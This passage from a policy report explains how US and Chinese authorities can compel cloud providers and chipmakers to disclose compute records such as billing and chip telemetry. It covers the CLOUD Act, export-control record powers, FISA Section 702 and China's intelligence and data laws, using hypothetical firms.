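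The two readings usually agree about a parent company. If an American cloud company bought all of Selat's shares, its power to give Selat orders would satisfy both readings, even if nobody at headquarters had a login to Selat's systems. Hemmings and colleagues say a court would almost certainly find control.

Partial ownership makes the result harder to predict. US banking law has been suggested as a rough guide. It treats a company that holds 25 per cent of a bank's voting shares as controlling the bank, and presumes that a holding below 5 per cent does not give control. But 25 per cent may be too little where a majority owner objects, so an American investor with a 30 per cent stake in Selat might have to litigate whether it has control.

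The two readings can give opposite answers when the United States seeks a parent company's records through its subsidiary. Suppose Selat stays Malaysian-owned and sets up a separate subsidiary in Texas with three salespeople. The subsidiary has no legal right to demand files from its parent, so on the first reading it controls only its own records. On the second reading, the result depends on which records the salespeople can open. If they look up customers every day in the group's worldwide database, a court could order the subsidiary to produce records from it. If they have never had access to telemetry from the data centre, the subsidiary probably does not control that telemetry.

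US courts have ruled both ways on whether a subsidiary controls its parent's documents and so must produce them. In 2007 a federal court in Missouri ordered an American subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents because the two companies had overlapping management and the subsidiary had obtained documents on request before. In 2009 a court in New York declined to find control where the subsidiary could not obtain its parent's documents in the ordinary course of business and the companies kept separate books.

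A branch gives a company less protection than a subsidiary because it is not a separate company. If Selat's Texas office were a branch, a subpoena served there would be addressed to Selat itself, just as the Miami subpoena was addressed to the whole Bank of Nova Scotia. Even a separate subsidiary may not shield its parent. In the *Marc Rich* case of 1983, the federal appeals court in New York upheld a subpoena addressed to a Swiss commodities trader and served on its New York subsidiary. The court found jurisdiction over the Swiss parent because the suspected tax evasion involved both companies and had partly taken place in the United States.

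The Justice Department said in its 2019 white paper that the legal analysis is the same regardless of a provider's corporate structure. Hemmings and colleagues disagree because courts have repeatedly treated structure as one of the relevant facts. They add that the disagreement is smaller if the department meant only that formal corporate separation does not decide the question.

Research has found that courts tend to interpret control over records more broadly when the company holding them is a party to the case, because it has a reason to hide things. By the same logic, a neocloud suspected of breaking export rules could expect a broader interpretation than one whose customer is the suspect.

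Contractors can also have control of a company's records. Suppose Selat hires an American firm to do its billing. The firm handles Selat's invoices as part of its daily work, so a US court could find that it controls them even though Selat owns them. Describing the firm as only a "data processor", EU law's term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, would make no difference. In a 2019 case in Alaska, a federal court found that a company running a database for the state government had possession and custody of it. But Hemmings and colleagues think a court is far less likely to find control if a contractor has a right to open a database and has never done so.

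These decisions mostly come from civil lawsuits, so they are only a guide to how a judge would treat a demand under the CLOUD Act.

### Challenging a demand

The CLOUD Act gave cloud providers a new way to challenge demands that conflict with foreign law, but it applies only to demands for content. Cloud companies often point to this right, and AWS lists it among the Act's additional safeguards. Under section 2703(h) of the U.S. Code, a provider may file a special motion when the government requires it to disclose "the contents of a wire or electronic communication". It cannot use this motion to challenge a demand for invoices or usage logs.

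A provider can use the CLOUD Act to challenge a demand for content only if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. Microsoft lists agreements with only the United Kingdom and Australia, so a conflict with Malaysian or Chinese law would not qualify. The provider normally has 14 days to file the challenge.

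A provider that wants to resist a demand for usage records still has several options:

- It can object to the burden. A judge can cancel or narrow an order under section 2703(d) if the records are "unusually voluminous" or if compliance would otherwise impose an undue burden. A federal court can do the same to a grand jury subpoena that is "unreasonable or oppressive".
- It can dispute the US court's jurisdiction, or deny that it controls the records.
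- It can argue that the government has asked for too much with too weak a form of process, for example by using a subpoena to demand itemised chip usage.
- It can ask the court to consider a conflict with foreign law under older judge-made principles of comity, which the CLOUD Act expressly left in place. A later section explains how courts weigh such conflicts.

Section 2703(h) also gives providers two procedural advantages for content that it does not give them for usage records. A provider that files the special motion about content does not normally have to hand over the data while the court decides. The provider may also tell the qualifying foreign government about the demand, even if a secrecy order is in force, when the customer is that country's national or resident. For usage records, a provider would have to ask the judge for a delay, and the foreign government might never learn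 that US prosecutors had the records.

### Secrecy orders

The government does not have to tell a customer when it obtains non-content records. The provider can still tell the customer unless a court forbids it. Section 2705 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets the government apply for an order barring the provider from telling anyone else about the demand for as long as the court considers appropriate.

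Secrecy orders are common. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 1,823 of them, attached to 32 per cent of its US legal demands. Federal authorities obtained 1,473 of these orders. Microsoft says it challenges orders it considers unsupported by law and tells business customers about a demand once the order expires.

A secrecy order could keep several parties from learning that compute records were disclosed. Suppose Selat's new American owner received a subpoena, with a secrecy order, for the name and payment details of the developer with the Hangzhou parent. The owner could not tell the developer, and it would need an exception from the court to ask a Malaysian regulator whether disclosure was allowed.

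### How often does this happen?

Microsoft publishes the most detailed figures on business customers. Its *Government Requests Report* records 190 law enforcement requests worldwide about enterprise customers' accounts between July and December 2025. Microsoft had to provide data in 94 cases, 45 involving content and 49 involving only non-content data. US authorities received content belonging to three non-US enterprise customers whose data were stored outside the United States.

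| Period | Requests about enterprise customers | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US authorities | Of these, in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January to June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, July to December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, January to June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, July to December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

The total is at most 14 customers in two years, which is tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, but foreign storage did not prevent disclosure in those cases. The European customer in the first half of 2025 was a US government contractor.

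Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it did not disclose to the US government any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States between 2020, when it began reporting such disclosures, and June 2025.

Google publishes a separate count of requests about business customers every six months. According to its *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information*, Google includes Google Cloud accounts that it bills through offline invoicing and office software customers with more than 50 user accounts. Microsoft includes organisations that buy more than 50 accounts for a commercial service or subscribe to Azure, its cloud platform. The companies' totals are hard to compare because these definitions differ.

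More importantly, the Microsoft and Amazon figures on data stored abroad cover only content. Microsoft's 49 non-content disclosures could include foreign customers' invoices, login addresses or usage logs, but the published figures do not show how many went to US authorities or where the data were stored. AWS could likewise hand over a foreign customer's billing history and still accurately report zero disclosures of content stored abroad.

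Requests for non-content data are common at companies that report them separately from requests for content. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 224 requests for non-content data and 75 for content between July and December 2025. Anthropic reported 20 and 2 for the same months. Microsoft disclosed only non-content data in response to 61 per cent of requests about its consumer services, and content in response to 5 per cent. These figures are not a good proxy for a neocloud, but they show how much a count of content alone can miss.

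Microsoft's and Google's figures for business customers also leave out US national security demands. Microsoft reports these separately, in ranges of 500 and after a delay, without saying how many concern business customers. It also groups requests that it redirected to the customer with those it rejected, although the customer may then have given the government the data.

All these counts also end before the remote access rule took effect in November 2026. Until then, US authorities had less reason to ask a cloud company how many chips a foreign customer was renting. Even if someone published the number of past demands for such records, a low number would be a poor guide to the next few years.

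### Is the risk overstated?

In a post on its security blog, AWS calls it "simply false" that the CLOUD Act gives the US government unfettered access to cloud data, and says that law enforcement can compel disclosure only by meeting the standard for a warrant. AWS is right that access isn't unfettered, because the government has to make a legal demand for specific data. It is also right that the government needs a warrant for content, but a subpoena is enough for subscriber records. AWS has a commercial interest in the question because it sells cloud services to foreign companies that worry about US access.

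AWS also says that it has designed its servers so that its own staff cannot read what customers run on them, and that it can respond to a demand only if it is technically able to. This is a serious argument that AWS could not hand over customers' code and model weights, but it does not apply to billing records, because AWS has to know what a customer used in order to charge for it.

The CLOUD Act doesn't give officials a login to anyone's database, but some European politicians have exaggerated its reach. Sophie in 't Veld, then a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wrote in 2019 that it gave Americans "direct access to European databases". The French government called the Act harmful to its "digital sovereignty", and some French companies accused the United States of enabling economic espionage.

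At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, senators questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, under oath. They asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens, entrusted to Microsoft through a state purchasing body, would never go to US authorities without the French authorities' explicit agreement. He said he could not guarantee it, and added that such a transfer had never happened.

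Both parts of his answer fit the other evidence. Microsoft provides its European services through an Irish subsidiary. That company and its own subsidiaries own or lease all of Microsoft's European data centres. Because the Irish company's parent is American, a US court would very probably find that the parent controls the data. But Microsoft's published figures show very few disclosures of European business customers' content.

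Hemmings and colleagues come closer to the vendors' view. They say the Act mainly confirms powers that courts had already recognised, and that some European concerns rest on a misunderstanding of how it fits with the rest of US law. Their funding came from co-author Swire's Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, the Cross-Border Data Forum, a Georgia Tech research institute and the Hewlett Foundation's cyber programme. Swire was also senior counsel at the law firm Alston & Bird. Their account of the case law still suggests that moving records to a foreign subsidiary is unlikely to protect them.

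Sceptics who doubt that storing data abroad protects it from US demands have the better legal argument when it comes to compute records. Section 2713 covers records as well as content, wherever the provider keeps them, and the strongest protections that vendors cite apply only to content. Storing records abroad may still slow prosecutors down. According to AWS, a Justice Department policy of May 2023 requires prosecutors to get approval from the department's Office of International Affairs before they compel a provider in the United States to disclose evidence they know is abroad. Guidance from 2017 also advises them to go directly to a business customer rather than to its cloud provider, unless there are special circumstances, which could well include a suspicion that the customer is evading export controls. Both are internal policies that the department can change without Congress.

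## What can the United States demand from a chipmaker?

The CLOUD Act may not apply to a chipmaker. It covers companies that carry messages or offer the public computer storage or processing, and a company that only sells chips does neither. But the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, also limits what covered companies may give the government, so a chipmaker outside it has fewer duties and its customers have fewer protections. US authorities have several other ways to get a chipmaker's records, and some of them require neither a judge nor a suspected crime.

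### Is a telemetry service a cloud service?

A chipmaker that also rents out computing power is a cloud provider for that part of its business. A hosted telemetry service like Larkfield's, which shows customers their readings through a web portal, is harder to classify.

There is a good argument that the Act covers Larkfield as a "remote computing service". Larkfield stores Selat's readings and turns them into charts and alerts, and does both over the internet. When Congress wrote the definition in 1986, a Senate report gave the example of businesses that sent their records to a distant computer for processing, which is roughly what Selat does.

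Larkfield could answer that it is a manufacturer supporting its own product. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider, although it took bookings through its website and kept passengers' data. Only owners of Larkfield's chips can use the telemetry service, so Larkfield might also deny that it serves "the public". And if it studies the readings to learn which parts fail, it is using them for its own purposes as well as the customer's.

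The comparison with JetBlue seems weak for the customer portal, because JetBlue kept records of its own sales, whereas Larkfield processes Selat's data for Selat. It is stronger for anonymous fault data that only Larkfield uses. In any case, a company can be a covered provider for one service and not for another, so a ruling about the telemetry would not extend to Larkfield's sales ledger.

Prosecutors might not want to win this argument. Coverage would give them the CLOUD Act's explicit reach over data abroad, but they would also have to follow tiered rules for legal process, which require a court order for most usage records. Selat could argue that its telemetry is content, and that the government therefore needs a warrant, because Selat's servers sent the readings to Larkfield for storage. Larkfield's own use of the readings would weaken that argument, since the Act's protection for stored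 content applies to data that a provider holds solely to store or process for the customer.

### Powers that apply to any company

Four powers do not depend on whether the chipmaker is a cloud provider:

| Power | Trigger | Judge's role | Reach abroad | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS request to inspect records | A transaction that US export rules cover | None | Extends to anyone abroad whom the rules require to keep records | Civil or criminal penalties, or loss of the right to export |
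| BIS subpoena | Enforcement of export controls | Enforces the subpoena if the company refuses | Records the company controls, if a US court has jurisdiction over it | Contempt of court |
| Grand jury subpoena | A criminal investigation | Can cancel or narrow the subpoena, or enforce it | Records the company controls, if a US court has jurisdiction over it | Contempt of court, often with a daily fine |
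| Congressional subpoena | An inquiry into a subject on which Congress could legislate | Usually none until someone refuses | Weak against foreign companies with no US presence | Up to a year in prison, after a criminal trial |

### Export records

BIS's *Part 762*, which sets out the record-keeping rules of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export from the United States, or in a known re-export, transfer or diversion of exported goods. That person must keep contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other records "pertaining to" the transaction. The regulations exempt 36 kinds of document, including sales summaries and most warranty certificates, but not telemetry.

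The five-year retention period runs from the latest relevant event. If Larkfield ships chips to Selat in March 2026 and learns that Selat moved them to Indonesia in June 2028, it must keep the records until June 2033. Once any US agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. A preservation request to a cloud provider lasts at most 180 days.

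A BIS official can ask a company in the United States to produce the required records for inspection and copying, free of charge. The company may also have to supply equipment, as well as staff who know how to find the records. If it refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the court must give the company notice and a hearing before ordering it to comply. If the company disobeys the order, the court can punish it for contempt.

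A company has few grounds for resisting at that hearing. In *Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the agency need only have authority for the inquiry, make a reasonably definite demand and seek relevant information. BIS does not need probable cause or an open criminal case.

It is less certain that a company must keep all telemetry as records. A reading that places one of Selat's chips in Indonesia surely pertains to a transfer or diversion, but an hourly temperature reading from a chip that never moved may not. Section 4820, however, gives the Commerce Department a wider power to obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the statute. BIS could also make telemetry a condition of an export licence, because the duty to produce records covers those that a licence requires.

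People and companies abroad must also produce records on request if export rules or a licence require them to keep those records. So if Selat obtained a licence under the remote access rule, BIS could ask it directly for the customer files the licence required. The regulations mention subpoenas and enforcement by a US court only for people in the United States. But BIS can refuse future licences, which may worry a neocloud more than a subpoena it can ignore.

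Under 50 U.S.C. § 4819, a chipmaker breaks the law if it fails to do anything the export rules require, including keeping and producing records. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $200 million sale, the maximum is $400 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also bar a violator from exporting. Few chipmakers would risk these penalties to withhold a customer's telemetry.

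### Grand jury subpoenas for records abroad

Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to get a chipmaker's sales records, emails or telemetry if they may be relevant to a criminal investigation. In *R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company that challenges a subpoena as irrelevant must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material would help the investigation.

A grand jury or administrative subpoena can reach records abroad without the CLOUD Act. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* treats these subpoenas as powers separate from the Stored Communications Act, and notes that the CLOUD Act settled the international reach of that statute only. The older cases about banks and traders still matter for a chipmaker that the statute doesn't cover.

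The contempt fine in the Bank of Nova Scotia case was $25,000 a day and totaled $1,825,000. The Marc Rich company faced a fine of $50,000 a day for withholding documents in Switzerland. The appeals court held that the company had to produce the documents if it controlled them, wherever it kept them.

Larkfield is in a weaker position than either company was. It is American, so it cannot dispute jurisdiction as Marc Rich did, and it can retrieve its telemetry from anywhere in the world. Moving the database from Oregon to Ireland would not give it a good reason to refuse unless Irish or EU law forbade the disclosure. US courts have more recently imposed daily fines on Chinese banks, in a case that a later section covers.

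Grand jury secrecy rules bind jurors and prosecutors but generally not witnesses, so Larkfield could usually tell Selat about the subpoena unless a judge ordered it not to. But it would have no general duty to do so, and a chipmaker under political pressure over exports might prefer to keep quiet.

### Congressional subpoenas

Congress can investigate any subject it could pass a law on, including chip exports. A committee with subpoena power can demand a chipmaker's documents without asking a judge. If the company or its chief executive refuses, the full House or Senate can refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying congressional subpoenas. The threat is weaker if the administration does not want to prosecute.

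A committee would struggle to enforce a subpoena against a Malaysian company with no US presence, but it could still ask that company's American supplier for records about the company.

Congress can also see export records more easily under section 4820, which requires the Commerce Department to give a committee with jurisdiction any information it has obtained under the export control rules if the committee's chair or most senior minority member asks. This covers licence applications and would cover telemetry from an inspection. The committee may not disclose confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. A foreign customer's records could therefore pass from a chipmaker to BIS and then to politicians of both parties without a subpoena.

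### Section 702 and intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies compel US providers to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States, and it requires neither a suspected crime nor an export. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Agencies select targets by phone number or email address. The US government estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

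Section 702 is a power to collect communications, so it is a poor way to get a whole sales ledger or telemetry database. It could still reveal individual compute records. If Selat's Malaysian sales manager used an American email service, an agency that targeted the manager's account could read the invoices sent to the developer with the Hangzhou parent.

In 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that must help. The new wording, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-27* (2024), adds any other service provider with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The U.S. Code excludes hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants from this new category.

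The change followed a secret ruling by the FISA court that a certain kind of company did not have to assist. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposed the change, the *New York Times* identified that company as a data centre for cloud computing. In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee described the wording as a "technical modification" that would close an intelligence gap left by litigation. In a May 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil liberties groups asked the government to reveal which type of provider it had in mind. A later proposal would have limited the new category, but only by referring to a classified court opinion (Restore the Fourth, *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified*).

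The 2024 wording therefore appears to cover data centre operators within US jurisdiction, although the government has not officially said which type of provider it wanted to reach. Companies that rent out computing were probably already covered as remote computing services. The change matters more for operators that lease only space, power and cooling but have staff who can get to the servers.

A chipmaker might be covered too. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center expert and critic of the law, told Congress that the amendment reaches "a dizzying range" of US companies and organisations. Larkfield's repair engineers have access to customers' servers, so the wording could fit its repair business. The wording is a much poorer fit for a program that only reads temperatures and serial numbers.

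Section 702 has since expired, but collection continues. Congress postponed its expiry from April 2026 and then failed to renew it. The section and the rest of Title VII of FISA were automatically repealed on 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had already approved another year of surveillance, which agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

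As of 18 November 2026, Congress had not settled whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Companies must still hand over data in the meantime. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this requirement in court, but advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) called for any renewal to revise the definition of a provider.

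### What investigators have sought from NVIDIA

US authorities used several of these powers in late 2026 while investigating whether companies had diverted NVIDIA's chips to China. The Justice Department subpoenaed NVIDIA as a witness, not a suspect, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

The US Justice Department's subpoenas to NVIDIA sought information about the alleged diversion of products made by Super Micro, an American server maker, and about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Super Micro said that Megaspeed had never been its customer. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

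The reports do not list the documents that prosecutors requested. Sales contracts and shipment records are likely candidates, since Megaspeed alone had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for NVIDIA hardware covered by export controls. NVIDIA's telemetry may have been of limited use because the monitoring service was optional for most of the year. Around November, NVIDIA began requiring the service for Southeast Asian firms that wanted official partner status, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Prosecutors could therefore request far more telemetry in a future case.

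The Commerce Department was also investigating Megaspeed. On 19 November, House Democrats wrote to the department to ask whether NVIDIA had influenced that investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed NVIDIA under state law. *Bonta on Nvidia* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted to know whether chips or confidential information had gone to China and whether the company had misled investors. A state government, as well as the federal government, could therefore obtain a foreign customer's records.

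Congress mostly asked executives and officials to appear or give briefings. House Republicans considered a subpoena for NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang (ABC News, *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days later, three committee chairmen asked a second time for Huang, NVIDIA's general counsel and a Commerce Department official to appear (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked NVIDIA and the Commerce Department for briefings (*Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*). Huang answered questions behind closed doors at the start of December.

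### The easier route to a foreign customer's telemetry

Suppose a US official wants to know how heavily Selat's 2,000 rented chips ran last quarter. Prosecutors seeking a court order under section 2703(d) to get this information from Selat would need jurisdiction over a Malaysian company, a criminal investigation and specific facts to show a judge. BIS could instead ask Larkfield, arguing that usage readings help show whether Selat is using exported chips as the rules allow. US courts can easily reach Larkfield, which also depends on BIS for licences. Selat would not be involved and might never find out.

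Martin reports that NVIDIA promotes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for US export compliance, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that telemetry is unrelated to exports.

A chipmaker might also hand over telemetry voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids public cloud providers to give customers' records to the government without legal process, except in cases such as an emergency or customer consent. If the Act does not cover Larkfield, Selat has to rely on its contract or on privacy law for protection. In response to news of its subpoenas, NVIDIA said it cooperates with "all government requests for information".

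Selat's best defence may be that Larkfield is a cloud provider. The Act's limits apply to every government agency, so BIS should be able to subpoena a covered provider for a customer's name and payment details, but not for the customer's detailed telemetry. The Commerce Department would reply that Congress separately gave it power over export records. It is unclear which statute would prevail. Larkfield could avoid the dispute by requiring every customer, as a condition of service, to let it share telemetry with BIS.

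Once BIS has the telemetry, other agencies may get it too. Section 4820 lets the Commerce Department share licensing and enforcement information case by case with agencies that have no role in enforcing export controls. An intelligence agency could therefore obtain a foreign laboratory's usage data from Commerce without using Section 702.

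## What can China demand, and from whom?

Chinese police and state security officers can demand records from companies and people in China without a judge's approval, and a company that objects is unlikely to stop them in court. For compute records, whether someone in China can open them or controls the company that holds them matters more than the one article of the National Intelligence Law that foreign debate about these powers has mostly focused on.

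### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires that every organisation and citizen "shall, according to the law, provide support and assistance to and cooperate with" state intelligence work. They must also "keep secret the State intelligence work that they know". Under the article, the state protects those who help. The quotations are from the English version used in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling.

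Four later articles matter for records:

- Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require organisations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".
- Article 16 lets intelligence officers, with approval and on showing their credentials, enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and read or take files and other materials.
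- Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment there. The agency must later return what it took, pay a fee and compensate the owner for losses.

Translators disagree about how strongly Article 14 is worded. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates the key phrase as "may demand", while the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

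The law does not define intelligence. Article 2 ties intelligence work to President Xi Jinping's "overall national security concept", which Tanner thinks could cover virtually any military, economic, social or technological issue. That range would easily include a foreign laboratory's use of AI chips.

Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. Tanner notes that the law does not distinguish obstruction from merely failing to help. Article 27 gives people the right to report officers who exceed their powers, and the authorities must investigate and tell the complainant the result. But the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand during the investigation.

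### Does Article 7 create a duty to hand over data?

Many Western officials and commentators read Article 7 as a general duty to give Chinese intelligence agencies whatever they ask for, in China or abroad. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, gives the strongest version of this view, calling cooperation "a requirement for all Chinese everywhere". Tanner argues more cautiously that the 2017 law obliges people to help Chinese agencies collect intelligence, whereas the earlier Counter-Espionage Law mostly required them to help stop foreign spies.

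The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted the broad reading when it barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) argued that Article 7 sets no apparent limit on the kind of help officials can demand, and cited Mannheimer Swartling on the law's "unusually broad scope of application". That citation is weak support, because the firm read an English translation literally, in the light of public international law, and expressly did not interpret the law as part of China's own legal system.

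Jeremy Daum, a scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and others treat Article 7 as a statement of principle that creates no power by itself. Much in the text supports this view. Article 7 is in the opening chapter of general provisions, close to articles about officers' loyalty and rewards for good service. It names no agency, procedure or type of record. It requires people to help "according to the law", so the power to demand a particular file, and the limits on that power, presumably have to come from another provision.

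The drafting history can support either side. A May 2017 draft listed who had to help, including "enterprises", but the final version replaced the list with "organizations". Mannheimer Swartling infers from this that legislators wanted a catch-all term. Tanner sees the change as a concession that made the law less explicit about companies, though he doubts it helps foreign businesses much in practice.

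The narrow reading fits the wording of Article 7 better, but it gives a company little protection, because Articles 14 and 16 do give powers to named agencies and their officers. Article 16 lets an officer read or take material such as a customer file.

#### The opinion for Huawei

Huawei had an obvious interest in a narrow reading. In May 2018 it gave the FCC a 37-page opinion that it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put four of its claims to other lawyers:

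- No law empowers the authorities to make Huawei build backdoors (hidden means of access) into its networks.
- Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests.
- The National Intelligence Law does not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- Officials can ask for help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific purposes.

Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. That argument is also the claim least relevant to compute records, since an official does not need a backdoor to see a customer's bill. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse" to help with national security matters and investigations. Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, thought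 territorial limits were "a red herring", because a company that refused the state would face consequences regardless of the law.

Huawei also had the London-based law firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. Clifford Chance found the analysis sound but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, yet Huawei's publicity in Poland included it among "independent legal opinions".

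Reynolds reports in *US Legal Expert* that Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, made a more basic criticism. Clarke argued that both firms had assumed Chinese courts could hold the government to the letter of the law. "Chinese courts do not operate as a check on the state," he wrote. "They are an arm of the state." He also thought Huawei's foreign subsidiaries offered little protection, because Chinese officials could give orders to the parent company, which controls them.

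Huawei commissioned a rebuttal that called Clarke's interpretation unsupported by evidence. It pointed out that companies can sue Chinese government bodies under the Administrative Procedure Law and that a public directory lists millions of such cases. These cases show that Chinese officials do face lawsuits, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if a company sued an intelligence agency over a secret demand. The FCC also noted that the Chinese law expert Huawei relied on had conceded that his opinion did not take political realities into account.

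In *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, Williams (2020) considered it "inconceivable" that Chinese companies could meaningfully resist a government request for data. Williams directed the Yale centre where Daum works, and their positions are compatible, because a Chinese company may be unable to refuse a request even if Article 7 creates no power. According to the Canadian government's analysis, the law mostly made explicit what China's agencies had long done in practice. Repealing Article 7 would therefore hardly change a vendor's exposure.

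### Duties that deal with data directly

Three other laws give officials a route to records that does not depend on Article 7.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 is China's clearest legal basis for demanding data. When the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, they must go through "strict approval procedures", and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. The approval comes from within the government, not from a judge. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, and Article 35 does not separate content from non-content, so the same article covers model weights and invoices. Chinese agencies can use it for national security purposes without a criminal investigation, whereas a US prosecutor would need a criminal investigation to get a court order for detailed usage records,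 and a warrant to get model weights.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crime. It defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and those who provide services over them, which covers any cloud company in China and probably most companies with an office network. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fines for several offences and added an article on AI, but kept this duty. The law does not spell out what technical support includes, but the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 says that it includes decryption for telecoms and internet companies in terrorism cases. Encryption may therefore not keep a vendor's records unreadable if the vendor holds the keys in China.

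The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect electronic devices and obtain documents and data if a senior official of a city-level or higher bureau approves. Officers may take only what the task requires. The main uncertainty is what counts as espionage. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies, explains that the revision extended the definition beyond state secrets and intelligence to "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security".

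In one of the guide's examples, the manager of an agricultural company sold five types of parent rice seed to a foreign buyer. State secrecy officials classified the seeds as intelligence after appraising them, and in January 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The security agencies also penalised 17 other people. If rice seeds can be classified as intelligence, a list of the data centres where Chinese companies train their models could be too.

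| Law | Who must comply | What officials can ask for | Penalty for refusing | Route to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 14 and 16 | Organisations and citizens; officers can question any individual | "Necessary" help, answers, files and materials | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction; prosecution if it is a crime | A right to complain to the authorities, but no stated right to sue |
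| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organisations and individuals concerned | Data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | Fines of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for an organisation and 100,000 yuan for responsible staff | Can in principle challenge a fine |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators in China | Technical support and assistance | Fines for the operator and responsible staff | Can in principle challenge a fine |
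| Counter-Espionage Law (2023) | Individuals and organisations | Documents, data and access to devices | Fines under the Data Security Law; detention for some kinds of obstruction | Can challenge a penalty, after an official review |

The last column offers limited reassurance, because a company would mostly be contesting its punishment after refusing to comply, rather than asking a judge beforehand whether it had to. Chinese courts do not hear administrative lawsuits over "acts of state", such as defence and diplomacy, or over steps that the police or state security agencies take under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law. Even when a court accepts a case, the official decision normally stays in force during the proceedings. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path" for a company in Huawei's position.

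The fines would not trouble a large chipmaker. Its local managers may worry more about being detained, and the company may worry more about losing licences and sales.

### Three holders of compute records

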